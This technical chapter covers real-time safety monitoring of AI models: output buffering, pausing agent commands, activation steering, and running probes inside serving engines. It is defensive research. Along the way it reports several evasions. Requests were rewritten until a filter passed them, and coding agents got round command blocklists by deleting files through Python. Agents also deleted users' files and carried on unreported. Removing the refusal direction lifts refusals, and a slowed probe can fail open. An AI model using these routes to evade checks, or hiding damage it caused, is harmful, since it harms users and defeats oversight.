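For text, suppose the monitor raises its flag after the model has written $d$ harmful tokens, and that the system always holds back the latest $B$ tokens. The exposure is then

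$$E = \max(0,\ d - B).$$

If the flag comes after 12 harmful tokens, a 10-token buffer lets two of them through and a 20-token buffer lets none through. At 50 tokens a second, the longer buffer delays the text by 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2 for every user, whether or not their request is harmful.

The operator could also lower the threshold so that the flag comes earlier. The cost then falls on the harmless users whose answers the system interrupts. Cao and colleagues measured this trade for a model that generates video in short chunks and shows each one as soon as it is ready. They define exposure as

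$$E = \sum_{t=\nu}^{\min(\tau-1,\,N)} h_t,$$

where $\nu$ is the first harmful chunk, $\tau$ is the chunk at which the system stops, $N$ is the number of chunks, and $h_t$ is the number of harmful frames in chunk $t$. If the harm starts in the third chunk, the system stops at the fifth, and each chunk has 12 harmful frames, the viewer sees 24 of them. If the system stops at the third chunk or earlier, the exposure is zero.

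One guard for video generators is a small network that reads the generator's activations before each chunk of video becomes visible. Tests compared stopping the video at every flag with holding the flagged chunk while a video language model, which takes in moving images as well as text, examined it. The tests used 374 streams from unsafe requests and 225 from harmless ones, each 81 frames long.

| Response | Harmful frames shown | Harmless streams interrupted | Frames examined per harmless stream |
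|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Stop on the guard's flag | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Hold and check flagged chunks | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |
| Check every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |

When the guard could stop the video by itself, reducing interruptions greatly increased exposure. With a threshold meant to allow interruptions in 1% of harmless streams, viewers saw 18.82 harmful frames instead of 6.61. Adding the second check reduced both exposure and interruptions because, as in the example of a million conversations, a false flag caused only a short hold, so the guard could use a lower threshold. The holds added an average of 0.14 seconds to a harmless stream. The difference in interruptions is uncertain because 0.4% of 225 streams is a single stream.

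Using the guard's flags to choose which chunks the compute-intensive model checked also worked better than choosing at random. When the researchers did about the same amount of checking on randomly chosen chunks, viewers saw 37.20 harmful frames.

An even simpler method, a filter that refused suspicious requests before generation started, did better in this test. It left no exposure and blocked none of the harmless requests, because every unsafe request named the harm. The researchers then had the filter's own model rewrite blocked requests until they passed. On the 154 requests that got through this way, the unprotected generator showed 14.93 harmful frames on average, and holding and checking flagged chunks reduced that to 2.59.

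The guard was much less effective when the request changed partway through a video. It reduced exposure from 10.93 frames to only 6.63, while checking every chunk reduced it to 1.48. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the cache, which still held the harmless opening, so the picture changed before the activations did. A monitor of a chatbot might have a similar problem when a long, innocent conversation suddenly turns dangerous, but they didn't test that.

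### The pause before a tool call

With an agent, the system can avoid most of these trade-offs by having a second model read each complete command before it runs. The command can't take effect while it waits, however long the check takes.

When a flag is doubtful, pausing the command is also much better than blocking it. Sarfati ran the overwrite probe on 600 harmless commands from episodes in which the agent was only supposed to diagnose a bug, and the probe flagged ten (1.7%). Those episodes averaged about 21 commands each, so if the errors were independent, about 30% of these tasks would include at least one false flag. Blocking every flagged command would disrupt all of those tasks, whereas holding each one for a second while another model checked it would hardly be noticeable.

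If the system waits until the command has run, the damage may be permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover what was lost. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to report disasters than small mishaps, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. Still, an operator can't count on the agent to notice its own mistake.

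Even a careful check of a command may not reveal what it will do. Many agent systems block commands that match a list of dangerous patterns. Zhong and colleagues found that agents could get around such lists, for example by deleting a file through Python when the usual delete command was blocked. Agents can also do damage by accident. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is also the shell's abbreviation for that folder.

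Reading the agent's intention doesn't solve this problem. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explaining several cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to change the setting that stores the home folder's location to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Most of the cases occurred when the user had given the agent full access and turned off both the automatic review and the sandbox, which limits the files an agent can reach. A probe for destructive intentions might not raise a flag, because the model intended to delete only temporary files.

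Sarfati recommends pairing the probe with an exact safeguard, such as a snapshot of the files or a write-protected copy of the project. Comparing the files with a snapshot reveals every change, including the indirect overwrites that the probe tends to miss, but only after the command has run. A snapshot also makes it safer to let a doubtful command run, since the operator can restore the files afterwards.

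Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that routinely allows this kind of recovery. It keeps the agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and it takes snapshots so that the agent can inspect what a command did and undo it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the agent thought the changes fit its goal, but they were still in the separate layer, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed fewer decisions from the user.

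Snapshots can't undo everything. About 17% of the harmful operations in the reports were leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys, and restoring a file doesn't make a leaked secret private again. Snapshots also can't reverse an email that the agent has sent or a payment it has made. The system has to decide during the pause before the call whether to allow such actions, so YoloFS also lets users block access to sensitive files or require approval for it.

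## What happens when the monitor changes the activations?

Steering changes the model's computation, whereas stopping, holding and re-checking do not. It replaces the activation at one layer with an edited version, which the remaining layers use to compute the next token. This is attractive for a monitor because the direction used to flag the feature can also be tried for the edit, and the user gets an answer without a delay or refusal.

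There is fairly good evidence that steering can make harmful answers less common, but much weaker evidence that it can correct wrong answers.

### Four edits to one activation

In the toy example, the activation $h = (2, 1, 3)$ scored 2.0 along the cheating direction $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, while harmless texts average 0.7. The simplest edit subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha d$$

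With $\alpha = 1$ this gives (1.4, 0.2, 3). The score falls by exactly $\alpha$, whatever it was before, so here it drops to 1.0. Adding the multiple instead of subtracting it would strengthen the concept.

Another option is to remove everything that lies along the direction, which researchers call ablation:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

This gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), with a score of 0. Zero sounds neutral, but it is less than the 0.7 of ordinary harmless text.

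A cap lowers the score only as far as a chosen level $\tau$, and only if it is above that level:

$$h' = h - \max(h \cdot d - \tau,\ 0)\, d$$

With $\tau = 0.7$, the edit subtracts $1.3d$ and gives (1.22, −0.04, 3).

All three edits also change the activation's length, which may take it outside the range that the later layers normally receive. A rotation avoids this by turning the activation towards a harmless target $t$:

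$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \left[ \frac{\sin((1-\beta)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, \hat h + \frac{\sin(\beta\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, \hat t\, \right]$$

A hat marks a vector scaled to length one, $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, and $\beta$ is the fraction of that angle to rotate. The direction from the average cheating text to the average harmless one is $-d$, about 122 degrees away from $h$. Rotating $h$ a quarter of the way toward $-d$ gives (1.01, −0.62, 3.55). The length stays at 3.74, whereas ablation would have cut it to 3.16. But the third entry, which has nothing to do with cheating, rises from 3 to 3.55.

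The last column of the table applies each edit to the harmless token (1, −0.5, 3), which the monitor did not flag.

| Edit | $h$ afterwards | Score of $h$ | Score of the harmless token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3) | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Subtract $d$ once | (1.4, 0.2, 3) | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Remove the component | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 0.7 | (1.22, −0.04, 3) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Rotate a quarter of the way | (1.01, −0.62, 3.55) | 0.1 | −1.1 |

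Only the cap leaves the harmless token alone. The other edits need a separate rule for when to act.

The score of $h$ falls in every row, but this follows from the arithmetic and doesn't show what the model will write. If a system steers along $d$ and then reads the same probe at the same layer, it only confirms that the subtraction took place. To find out whether the edit worked, the system has to check something else, such as the text.

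### Steering always or only on a condition

The best-known steering direction is the one for refusal, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024 in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found it by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and adding it makes the model refuse.

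The simplest intervention is constant steering, in which the software adds the direction to the activations at every token of every conversation. A request for a soup recipe therefore gets the same push towards refusal as a request for instructions for making a bomb.

Lee and colleagues made the push conditional in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Their method, CAST, uses a condition vector $c$ as well as the refusal direction $r$:

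$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha r & \text{if the prompt's activation is similar enough to } c \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition works like a monitor's flag, so its mistakes lead to mistakes in steering. A false flag causes an unnecessary refusal, just as it would if the system blocked the answer outright.

### Capping at a normal level

A cap acts only when the activation leaves the permitted range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies one to a direction that represents the model's usual persona. This direction is the difference between the model's average activation when it answers as its ordinary self and its average when it plays many different roles. The further a model had drifted from its usual persona, the more likely it was to comply with a harmful request. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the usual persona, but the demon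 gave more harmful answers.

Since the usual persona is something to keep, the cap here is a floor:

$$h' = h - \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)\, v$$

where $v$ is the direction of the usual persona. If $h \cdot v$ is 1 and the floor is 4, the edit adds $3v$. If $h \cdot v$ is 5, nothing changes.

The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the values they had measured over 912,000 responses, some ordinary and some in a role. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, and settled on eight of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona willing to do harm, and it caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers had used the same tests to choose the best combination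 of layers and floor, so the 60% figure may be somewhat too high.

How selective a cap is depends on the sample used to define normal activations. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the persona direction in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B and compared each language's average ordinary activation with the floor calibrated on English. Only the English average was above the floor. The cap would therefore edit a typical harmless conversation in Spanish or Swahili, and it would change activations most in the languages with the least text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how capping affects the answers, so the edits might be harmless. They suggest calibrating the floor separately for each language.

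### TRACE: editing token by token

CAST decides once per prompt, while TRACE, the detector from Garg and colleagues that can also edit activations, decides again at every token. TRACE uses a codebook of 800 vectors instead of a single direction. Each vector represents a concept, meaning a recurring pattern in the activations. During training, a second network has to reconstruct the activations four layers later using only the codebook vectors, so training favors vectors that keep information the later layers need. When the model is running, TRACE assigns each new token to the nearest vector.

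TRACE scores each concept by the training responses in which it appears. If concept $c$ occurs in $N_c$ responses, $H_c$ of them harmful, and $r$ is the overall share of harmful responses, then

$$p_c = \frac{H_c + 10r}{N_c + 10}, \qquad s_c = \frac{p_c - r}{1 - r} \quad \text{when } p_c \ge r.$$

The tens pull rare concepts towards the average. With $r$ at one third, a concept that occurs in 50 responses, 40 of them harmful, gets $p_c = 0.72$ and $s_c = 0.58$. A concept seen once, in a harmful response, gets only $s_c = 0.09$. TRACE labels both as harmful because their scores are above zero. The label therefore means only that a concept occurs more often in harmful responses than in responses overall.

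Each harmful concept needs a harmless target. TRACE picks the benign concept whose average activation is closest, among those that occur in at least ten training responses. The direction of the edit is the difference between the two averages,

$$\Delta_c = \mu_{\text{benign}} - \mu_c.$$

The researchers had another language model name the concepts afterwards. In the most frequent pair with consistent names and safety labels, the harmful concept was guides to cyberattacks and the target was refusals of requests for information.

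The edit is the rotation from the toy example, with $\Delta_c$ as the target. The fraction of the angle to cover is

$$\beta = \lambda\, \frac{s_c}{s_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength and $s_{\max}$ is the highest score of any concept. With $\lambda = 0.75$ and $s_{\max} = 0.9$, the concept with a score of 0.58 is rotated a little under half of the way.

The edits depend only on the concept at the current token, so they can begin as soon as the model has written its first token, whether or not TRACE's cumulative risk has raised a flag.

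Garg and colleagues tested this on three models with about eight billion parameters and two sets of requests. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on WildGuard. Attack success is the share of responses that a judge model found harmful among the 284 requests whose original answer was harmful. The last column covers the 1,441 requests whose original answer was safe.

| Method | Attack success | Refusals on safe cases |
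|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.873 | 24.8% |
| Refusal direction, always added | 0.000 | 96.5% |
| Refusal direction, added by CAST | 0.278 | 49.0% |
| Reminder to be responsible, in the prompt | 0.289 | 32.6% |
| TRACE | 0.306 | 25.4% |

Always adding the refusal direction stopped every attack but made the model nearly useless. CAST, which steers only when its condition is met, kept about two thirds of the answers that constant steering would have lost. TRACE let through slightly more attacks than CAST but hardly changed the refusal rate.

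The refusal rate is a narrow measure of harm to ordinary users because it counts only stock phrases such as "I cannot". TRACE edited at least one token in 1,081 of the 1,441 safe responses, and about 11% of their tokens overall. If these edits made an answer vaguer or slightly wrong, the table would not show it.

TRACE edited about 63% of the tokens in harmful responses, and editing that many begins to degrade the text. Garg and colleagues tried four edit strengths on 200 harmful and 200 safe cases set aside for choosing a setting. They measured repetition by the share of distinct three-word sequences in each response and scored garbled responses as zero.

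| Strength $\lambda$ | Attack success | Distinct three-word sequences | Safe responses that became poor text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.790 | 0.82 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.54 | 10 |
| 0.75 (chosen) | 0.300 | 0.51 | 11 |
| 1.00 | 0.210 | 0.47 | 17 |

Most of the fall in attack success coincided with a sharp rise in repetition. A response that keeps repeating itself may no longer contain usable instructions, so a judge can fairly call it harmless, but the model hasn't given a better answer. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that degraded text may account for part of the improvement. Even the setting they used missed one of their own limits on text quality in three of the six combinations of model and dataset.

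The rotation may also matter less than its formula suggests. When the researchers instead added a large multiple of $\Delta_c$, attack success on the same cases was 0.455, the share of distinct sequences was 0.57, and four safe responses became poor text. These results are close to those from the rotation at a strength of 0.5.

The reminder in the prompt is a simpler alternative to all of these methods because it needs no access to the activations. On one of the other models, it matched TRACE's attack success of 0.592, with somewhat more refusals. TRACE did much better on the other set of requests, S-Eval, where attack success for Qwen3-8B was 0.062 with TRACE and 0.182 with the reminder. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared several ways of editing activations in models with up to eight billion parameters, and found that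 the edits often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompting the model.

### Does suppressing the feature correct the answer?

TRACE succeeds if it turns a harmful answer into any harmless one, such as a refusal, a warning or a change of subject. Correcting a mistake is harder because usually only one answer is right.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether a direction used to detect hallucinations (made-up facts) can also be used to correct them. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they trained probes to predict from its activations whether its answer would be right. They then took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added a multiple of it to the activations at the last token before the answer, in the layer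 where the probe worked best. They tried three positive and three negative multiples.

Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength. The result was the same when the researchers steered at the final layer, and when they let the software pick tokens at random.

Detection was also weak. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model gave to its own answer worked better than the probe. For Pythia-6.9B, that probability had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the probe. The probe's advantage is that it can be read before the model answers.

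A result of exactly zero is a little odd, because an edit that changes a wrong answer should occasionally produce the right one by luck. This edit may often have been too weak to change the answer, or strong enough to ruin it. Roy and colleagues changed one layer at one token, while TRACE edits most of the tokens in a harmful response. Roy and colleagues leave open whether the direction accompanies hallucination without causing it or the edit was badly calibrated.

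The models may also have lacked the right answers. GPT-2 Small answered 13% of the questions correctly. If the name of a river's source is not stored in the model, suppressing a feature for making things up can't supply it. The best possible response would be "I don't know", which counts as a failure on the test. That response could be quite valuable in monitoring, so the study is stronger evidence against using steering to correct facts than against using it to keep a model from inventing them.

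### A readable feature may not be the one the model uses

*Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a direction can contain information about a behaviour without helping to produce it. For example, Ma and Rui could read the upcoming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B but could almost never change it by intervening there.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, worked out what determines whether an edit has any effect. For a small edit $v$, the change in the probability of words that express a concept is approximately

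$$\sigma_p(Jv) \times \sigma_p(r) \times \mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv).$$

The matrix $J$ converts a change in the activation into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. The vector $r$ has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviation $\sigma_p$ and the correlation $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ weight each token by its current probability.

The factor $\sigma_p(Jv)$, called capacity, measures how much the edit shifts the tokens' scores relative to one another. Suppose the later layers of the toy model use only the third entry of the activation. Then edits along $d$ don't change the output, and the capacity is zero. Ablation would reduce the cheating score to 0 and the monitor would stop flagging the activation, but the model would write the same text as it would have without the edit.

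Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r)$, depends on how likely the concept already is. If the concept's words have a total probability of $q$, responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is 50% and about 0.1 when $q$ is 1% or 99%. A small edit therefore has little effect once the model is almost certain to continue with the concept, which is another reason to flag it early.

The correlation, or alignment, measures whether the scores shift toward the concept's words or toward unrelated ones. It varies with context and can be negative, in which case an edit meant to promote a concept suppresses it.

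Shafran and Geva tested these factors with 50 concepts in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of an edit by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. The output was typically sensitive to only 23 to 47 of several thousand directions, and the set changed with the context.

They also found that the directions learned by linear probes had less capacity than differences between averages. When they trained probes only on directions that the output is sensitive to, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. A developer could also use one direction to flag a concept and another to edit the activations. All these experiments promoted a concept. The formula works equally well for suppressing one when the edit is small, but suppressing a strong feature takes a large edit, and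 the researchers didn't test that.

A concept may also be spread over more than one direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a direction that can switch a model from one language to another. Removing this direction sometimes affected the output strongly but never completely erased the language, so the model must also represent the language in other ways.

### The concept can come back

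Later layers can partly undo an edit, even when it changes a feature that the model uses. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they disabled one layer of a model, later layers compensated for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. Such compensation might explain why the persona cap's developers had to apply it to several layers at once, though they did not test that explanation.

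The flagged feature can also return through earlier tokens. If a monitor flags the feature at the 40th token and the system starts steering at the 41st, the key-value cache still holds unedited entries for the first 40. Steering doesn't change those entries because it edits only the activations the model is currently computing.

The system could edit the cache itself. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that adds a vector to the stored keys and values of a chosen token. It does this once, after the model has read the prompt, and later tokens then attend to the altered entries. The method was developed partly because ordinary steering repeats its edit at every token, and the effects can accumulate across later layers and tokens and degrade the text. To remove a concept from the cache this way, the monitor would also have to determine which of the 40 tokens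 carry it.

The model can also return to the subject partway through its answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday things while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026). In one case they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability and strengthened a feature for body positions. The model began to explain standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a reasonable account of probability, even though the steering was still on.

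Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses. The four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. The test counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed a model that drifted back on track without comment.

The model can restart without detecting the steering, because reading its own off-topic text is enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the same off-topic opening, it restarted more often, in 7% to 13.5% of cases. Reading the text explains the restart but perhaps not everything that follows, because after restarting, the model stayed on topic better than it did after an equally long on-topic passage that the researchers had supplied.

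A self-correction rate of 3.8% is too low to defeat most safety steering. But the rate rose to 14.8% when the prompt included a sentence telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. A user who wanted instructions for malware could add the same sentence. The researchers steered models towards irrelevant topics rather than away from harmful ones, so their results don't show whether this would work.

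Suppressed behaviour can also reappear in a form the developer isn't measuring. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered small reasoning models away from checking their own work, and counted checks by looking for English words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". When Vitenko banned those words instead of steering, in one example the model checked its work in Chinese. At full steering strength, the smallest model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems, and counting English words couldn't show whether it had stopped checking in those attempts.

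### Steering at the right moment

Vitenko's study is also a good test of whether a monitor can make steering selective. Most of a reasoning model's checks change nothing, but a few correct a mistake. Vitenko built one fixed direction for continuing the solution and added it at every paragraph break. On easy school mathematics, this shortened the 1.7-billion-parameter model's output by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points in every model tested.

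Neither of Vitenko's two attempts at selective steering balanced length and accuracy better than the fixed direction did. The system should have been able to preserve the useful checks, because a probe could predict, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether the next paragraph would contain a check that corrects a wrong answer.

*SingProbe Technical Report* describes SingProbe-Med, the system with the most encouraging result for selective intervention. It reads the activations of AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion parameters, but does not edit them. Instead, it changes the scores of the candidate tokens just before the software picks one. Because it acts after the last layer, no later layer can compensate for the change.

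Four signals decide when it acts. $E_t$ measures whether the text makes a clinically important statement, and $G_t$ whether the answer as a whole is heading towards a harmful conclusion. $F_t$ predicts an error within the next 32 tokens, and $B_t$ marks the point at which an error has become recognisable. The system intervenes when

$$E_t \ge \gamma_E \ \text{ and } \ \big[\, G_t \ge \gamma_G \ \text{ or } \ \big(G_t \ge \gamma_C \ \text{ and } \ (F_t \ge \gamma_F \text{ or } B_t \ge \gamma_B)\big) \big],$$

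where each $\gamma$ is a threshold and $\gamma_C$ is lower than $\gamma_G$. Strong evidence of overall risk is enough by itself, while moderate evidence needs support from one of the two signals about timing.

To decide what to change, the Sing Team trained a version of the medical model on answers that contain errors, such as wrong doses or drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy. During an intervention, both versions score the next token, and the system combines their scores:

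$$\ell(v) = (1 + \alpha)\, \ell_{\text{model}}(v) - \alpha\, \ell_{\text{error}}(v)$$

Suppose the medical model gives the correct dose, "5 mg", a score of 2.0 and the wrong dose, "50 mg", a score of 2.2. The version trained on errors gives them 1.0 and 3.0. With $\alpha = 2$, the combined scores are 4.0 and 0.6, so the correct dose now ranks higher. Only the medical model's 50 most likely tokens can be chosen, which stops the subtraction from promoting nonsense.

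In the team's tests, intervening turned 12.58% of wrong answers into safe ones and another 12.45% into answers that the judges could not classify as either. Roughly three quarters stayed wrong. One reason may be that the first intervention sometimes came too late. Among the harmful answers where the team could locate a recognisable error, it came at or before the error in 55%, and in the rest the error was already in the text.

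Intervening selectively avoided most of the damage to the model's other abilities. When the team kept the intervention on constantly, scores fell on five of six general and medical benchmarks, including a drop from 66.7 to 60.0 on competition mathematics. When the intervention ran only if triggered by the four signals, it never started on five of the six benchmarks, so those scores did not change.

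Comparing this result with the 0% from Roy and colleagues is not a fair test of the two ways of steering, because SingProbe-Med works on a large specialist model that probably has the right answer available, uses a second model trained on typical errors, and acts over many tokens. The results do suggest that information about when to intervene helps most when the system also has separate information about what to write instead.

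The intervention isn't clearly worthwhile everywhere. It made 1.84% of the safe answers in the test wrong or doubtful. If 5% of a service's answers contained an error, 1,000 answers would include 50 wrong ones and 950 safe ones. The intervention would make about six of the wrong answers safe and about 17 of the safe answers worse. At these rates, at least 13% of answers would have to be wrong before it made more answers safe than it made worse. But the test set was full of medical risks, and the intervention would start less often in ordinary use. On HealthBench, a general medical benchmark, it started in 4.69% of cases, and the model's score rose from 88.8 to 90.1.

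## What does acting in real time demand of the computers that run the model?

Stopping, holding and steering all depend on reading the right activation in time. A researcher testing a probe can run one text at a time and pause the model while reading its activations. A commercial service runs its model through a serving engine, software that shares one copy of the model among many users and keeps the GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) as busy as possible. vLLM and SGLang are two common open-source engines. Much of what makes these engines fast also makes activations harder to read.

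### Many users in one batch

Once a GPU has fetched the model's weights from memory, it can apply them to 64 users' tokens almost as quickly as to one user's. The engine therefore batches tokens from many requests and passes them through the layers together. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave when their answers are complete, so the batch can change at every step. The engine also splits long prompts into chunks and may process a chunk of one user's prompt alongside single new tokens for other users.

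At each layer, this produces a table of numbers with one row per token, and nothing in a row identifies its user. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that anyone recording activations from such an engine has to reconstruct where each one came from.

Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes an open-source library that does this in vLLM while the model is generating. At each step, the library reads the engine's schedule, which lists the requests in row order. For each request, the schedule gives the number of tokens already processed, $c$, and the number to process now. Row number $\ell$ within that request's block, counting from zero, then holds the token at position

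$$c + \ell.$$

If the position is lower than the length of the prompt, the token belongs to the prompt. Otherwise it belongs to the answer.

Suppose requests A, B and C share a step. The engine is generating answers for A and C while it processes B's long prompt four tokens at a time (real chunks are much larger). A is finished after this step.

| Row | This step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, answer token 3 | B, prompt token 517 |
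| 1 | B, prompt token 513 | B, prompt token 518 |
| 2 | B, prompt token 514 | B, prompt token 519 |
| 3 | B, prompt token 515 | B, prompt token 520 |
| 4 | B, prompt token 516 | C, answer token 2 |
| 5 | C, answer token 1 | (empty) |

If a monitor still treated row 4 as B's, it would read C's token in the next step and stop B if that token looked harmful. A probe with a memory, like the Iris Cyber Probe, would also carry one user's history into another's score. Undercurrent prevents this by creating a separate copy of the probe for every request.

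### The right numbers in the row

Code that reads the correct row can still get the wrong numbers. For Llama and similar models, vLLM keeps the residual stream in two parts, the latest feed-forward output and the sum of what came before it. If the code reads only the first part, the probe receives a kind of activation it was never trained on. The mistake may go unnoticed because the probe still returns a score. Khatri checks for it by running small models in both vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, a simpler library for running models, and requiring the activations to agree to within one part in a thousand. Vitenko's steering code adds the two parts together before editing them.

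Large models pose another problem because they run on several GPUs, each of which may hold only part of a result. Goodfire recorded three billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, on machines with eight GPUs each. Its engineers read the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their partial results. They first copied each activation to a spare area of GPU memory and moved it to main memory later, because waiting for that transfer would have slowed the model drastically.

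Engines also save time by recording the GPU's operations at startup and replaying the recording at each step. vLLM makes a separate recording, called a CUDA graph, for each batch size (*Breaking the Ice*, 2026). A replay skips the Python code that Undercurrent uses to read activations, so Undercurrent works only with the recordings turned off, which slows the engine somewhat. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) solve this by including the reading or steering operation in the recording, and they describe the remaining overhead as small. Their plug-in can also steer individual requests, which Undercurrent can only stop.

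### Inline and asynchronous probes

Undercurrent's operator writes a short configuration file that lists which layers and tokens each probe reads, and whether the probe runs inline or asynchronously. An inline probe has to return its verdict before the model can go on. If $m_e$ is the number of activations that probe $e$ reads per step, the inline probes together lengthen each step by about

$$\Delta \approx \sum_e m_e\,(t_c + t_{p,e}),$$

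where $t_c$ is the time to copy one activation to main memory and $t_{p,e}$ is the time the probe takes to score it. The size of the language model doesn't appear in the formula, except through the length of the activation. Reading twice as many layers doubles the delay.

Khatri measured these times on a laptop without a GPU, using the small model GPT-2. A small neural network that needs about as much computation as a trained classifier took 160 microseconds per activation. Eight such networks added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds, or 2.7%. The same addition would be 6.4% of a 20-millisecond step. The effect on overall speed was too small to measure. Every setup with probes ran within 7% of the speed without them, and several were slightly faster, presumably by chance.

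These results are weak evidence of the overhead on a busy commercial server. A GPU takes much less time per step than the laptop did, so the probe and the copying would take up a larger share of each step. Khatri has not yet measured the overhead on a GPU and makes no claim about it.

For an asynchronous probe, the engine puts each activation in a queue and continues, and the probe works through the queue in order.

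### When a probe fails or falls behind

The operator can set a time limit for an inline probe and decide in advance what happens if the probe crashes or takes too long. The system can fail open, which means the model continues without the probe's result, or fail closed, which means the request stops. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety checks where unchecked output would be worse than a truncated answer.

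Whether to fail open or closed also depends on how often the probe runs. Suppose a probe checks every token and misses its time limit once in 10,000 checks, independently each time. Failing closed would cut off about 4% of 400-token answers. Failing open would leave an occasional token unchecked, and the next check would come 20 milliseconds later. That is a small risk for a concept that stays active over many tokens. But if the probe runs only once, at the end of the prompt, failing open means the request goes unchecked. An attacker who could slow the probe down could exploit this.

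After five timeouts or errors in a row, Undercurrent logs a warning and switches the probe to its default mode, which has no time limit. This is meant to avoid waiting for a timeout at every token, but a slow probe would then delay each token until it finishes. The operator's choice to fail open or closed on a timeout would no longer apply. An operator who relies on the probe for safety should therefore treat the warning as urgent.

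An asynchronous probe's queue can fill up. If the model writes a token every 20 milliseconds and the probe needs 25 milliseconds to score one, the queue grows by one activation every five tokens. Undercurrent's default queue holds 32, so it is full after about 160 tokens, or 3.2 seconds. The system then drops the oldest activation by default, but the operator can have it drop the newest or make the model wait instead. With the default, the probe in this example would miss one token in five, and its verdicts would come about two thirds of a second late.

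Khatri tested all three policies with an artificially slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as GPT-2 took to write a token. Under the two policies that drop activations, the model kept its normal speed but the probe missed about half of them. When the model waited for the probe, the probe missed none, but throughput fell by 53%. Missing half of the tokens may not matter much for a probe that scores each one separately, but it could matter a great deal for a probe with memory, because it was trained on unbroken sequences.

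### Stopping one request in a shared batch

A flag in vLLM can't stop a request immediately. The engine schedules a whole step for the batch before it checks whether any request has been cancelled, so the flagged request produces at least one more token, and perhaps a few more under heavy load. If the engine and the probe run in separate processes, the flag can arrive up to one step later. A system that shows text to users therefore has to hold back at least the last few tokens for a flag to take effect before they appear. The delay is usually harmless for an agent's command, which can wait.

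The simpler Hugging Face version of Undercurrent handles one request at a time and can stop it before the next token. Khatri trained a rough toxicity probe for GPT-2 and prompted the model with an insult. The probe flagged the insult while the model was processing the prompt, and generation ended after one token, a line break.

Pausing to wait for a check's result causes more trouble than stopping generation. All the rows in a batch go through the layers together, so if the engine pauses at layer 20 for one user's probe, every other user waits too. With 64 users who each receive 50 tokens a second, a one-second pause holds up 3,200 tokens, 3,150 of them for users whose requests weren't being checked. Undercurrent warns operators about this when they set up a timed wait in vLLM. A slow check has to run outside the batch while the engine keeps serving everyone else.

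### A budget of 20 milliseconds

A model that generates 50 tokens a second has 20 milliseconds for each token. The table compares a probe that takes one millisecond with another language model that takes one second, for a single user receiving a 400-token answer.

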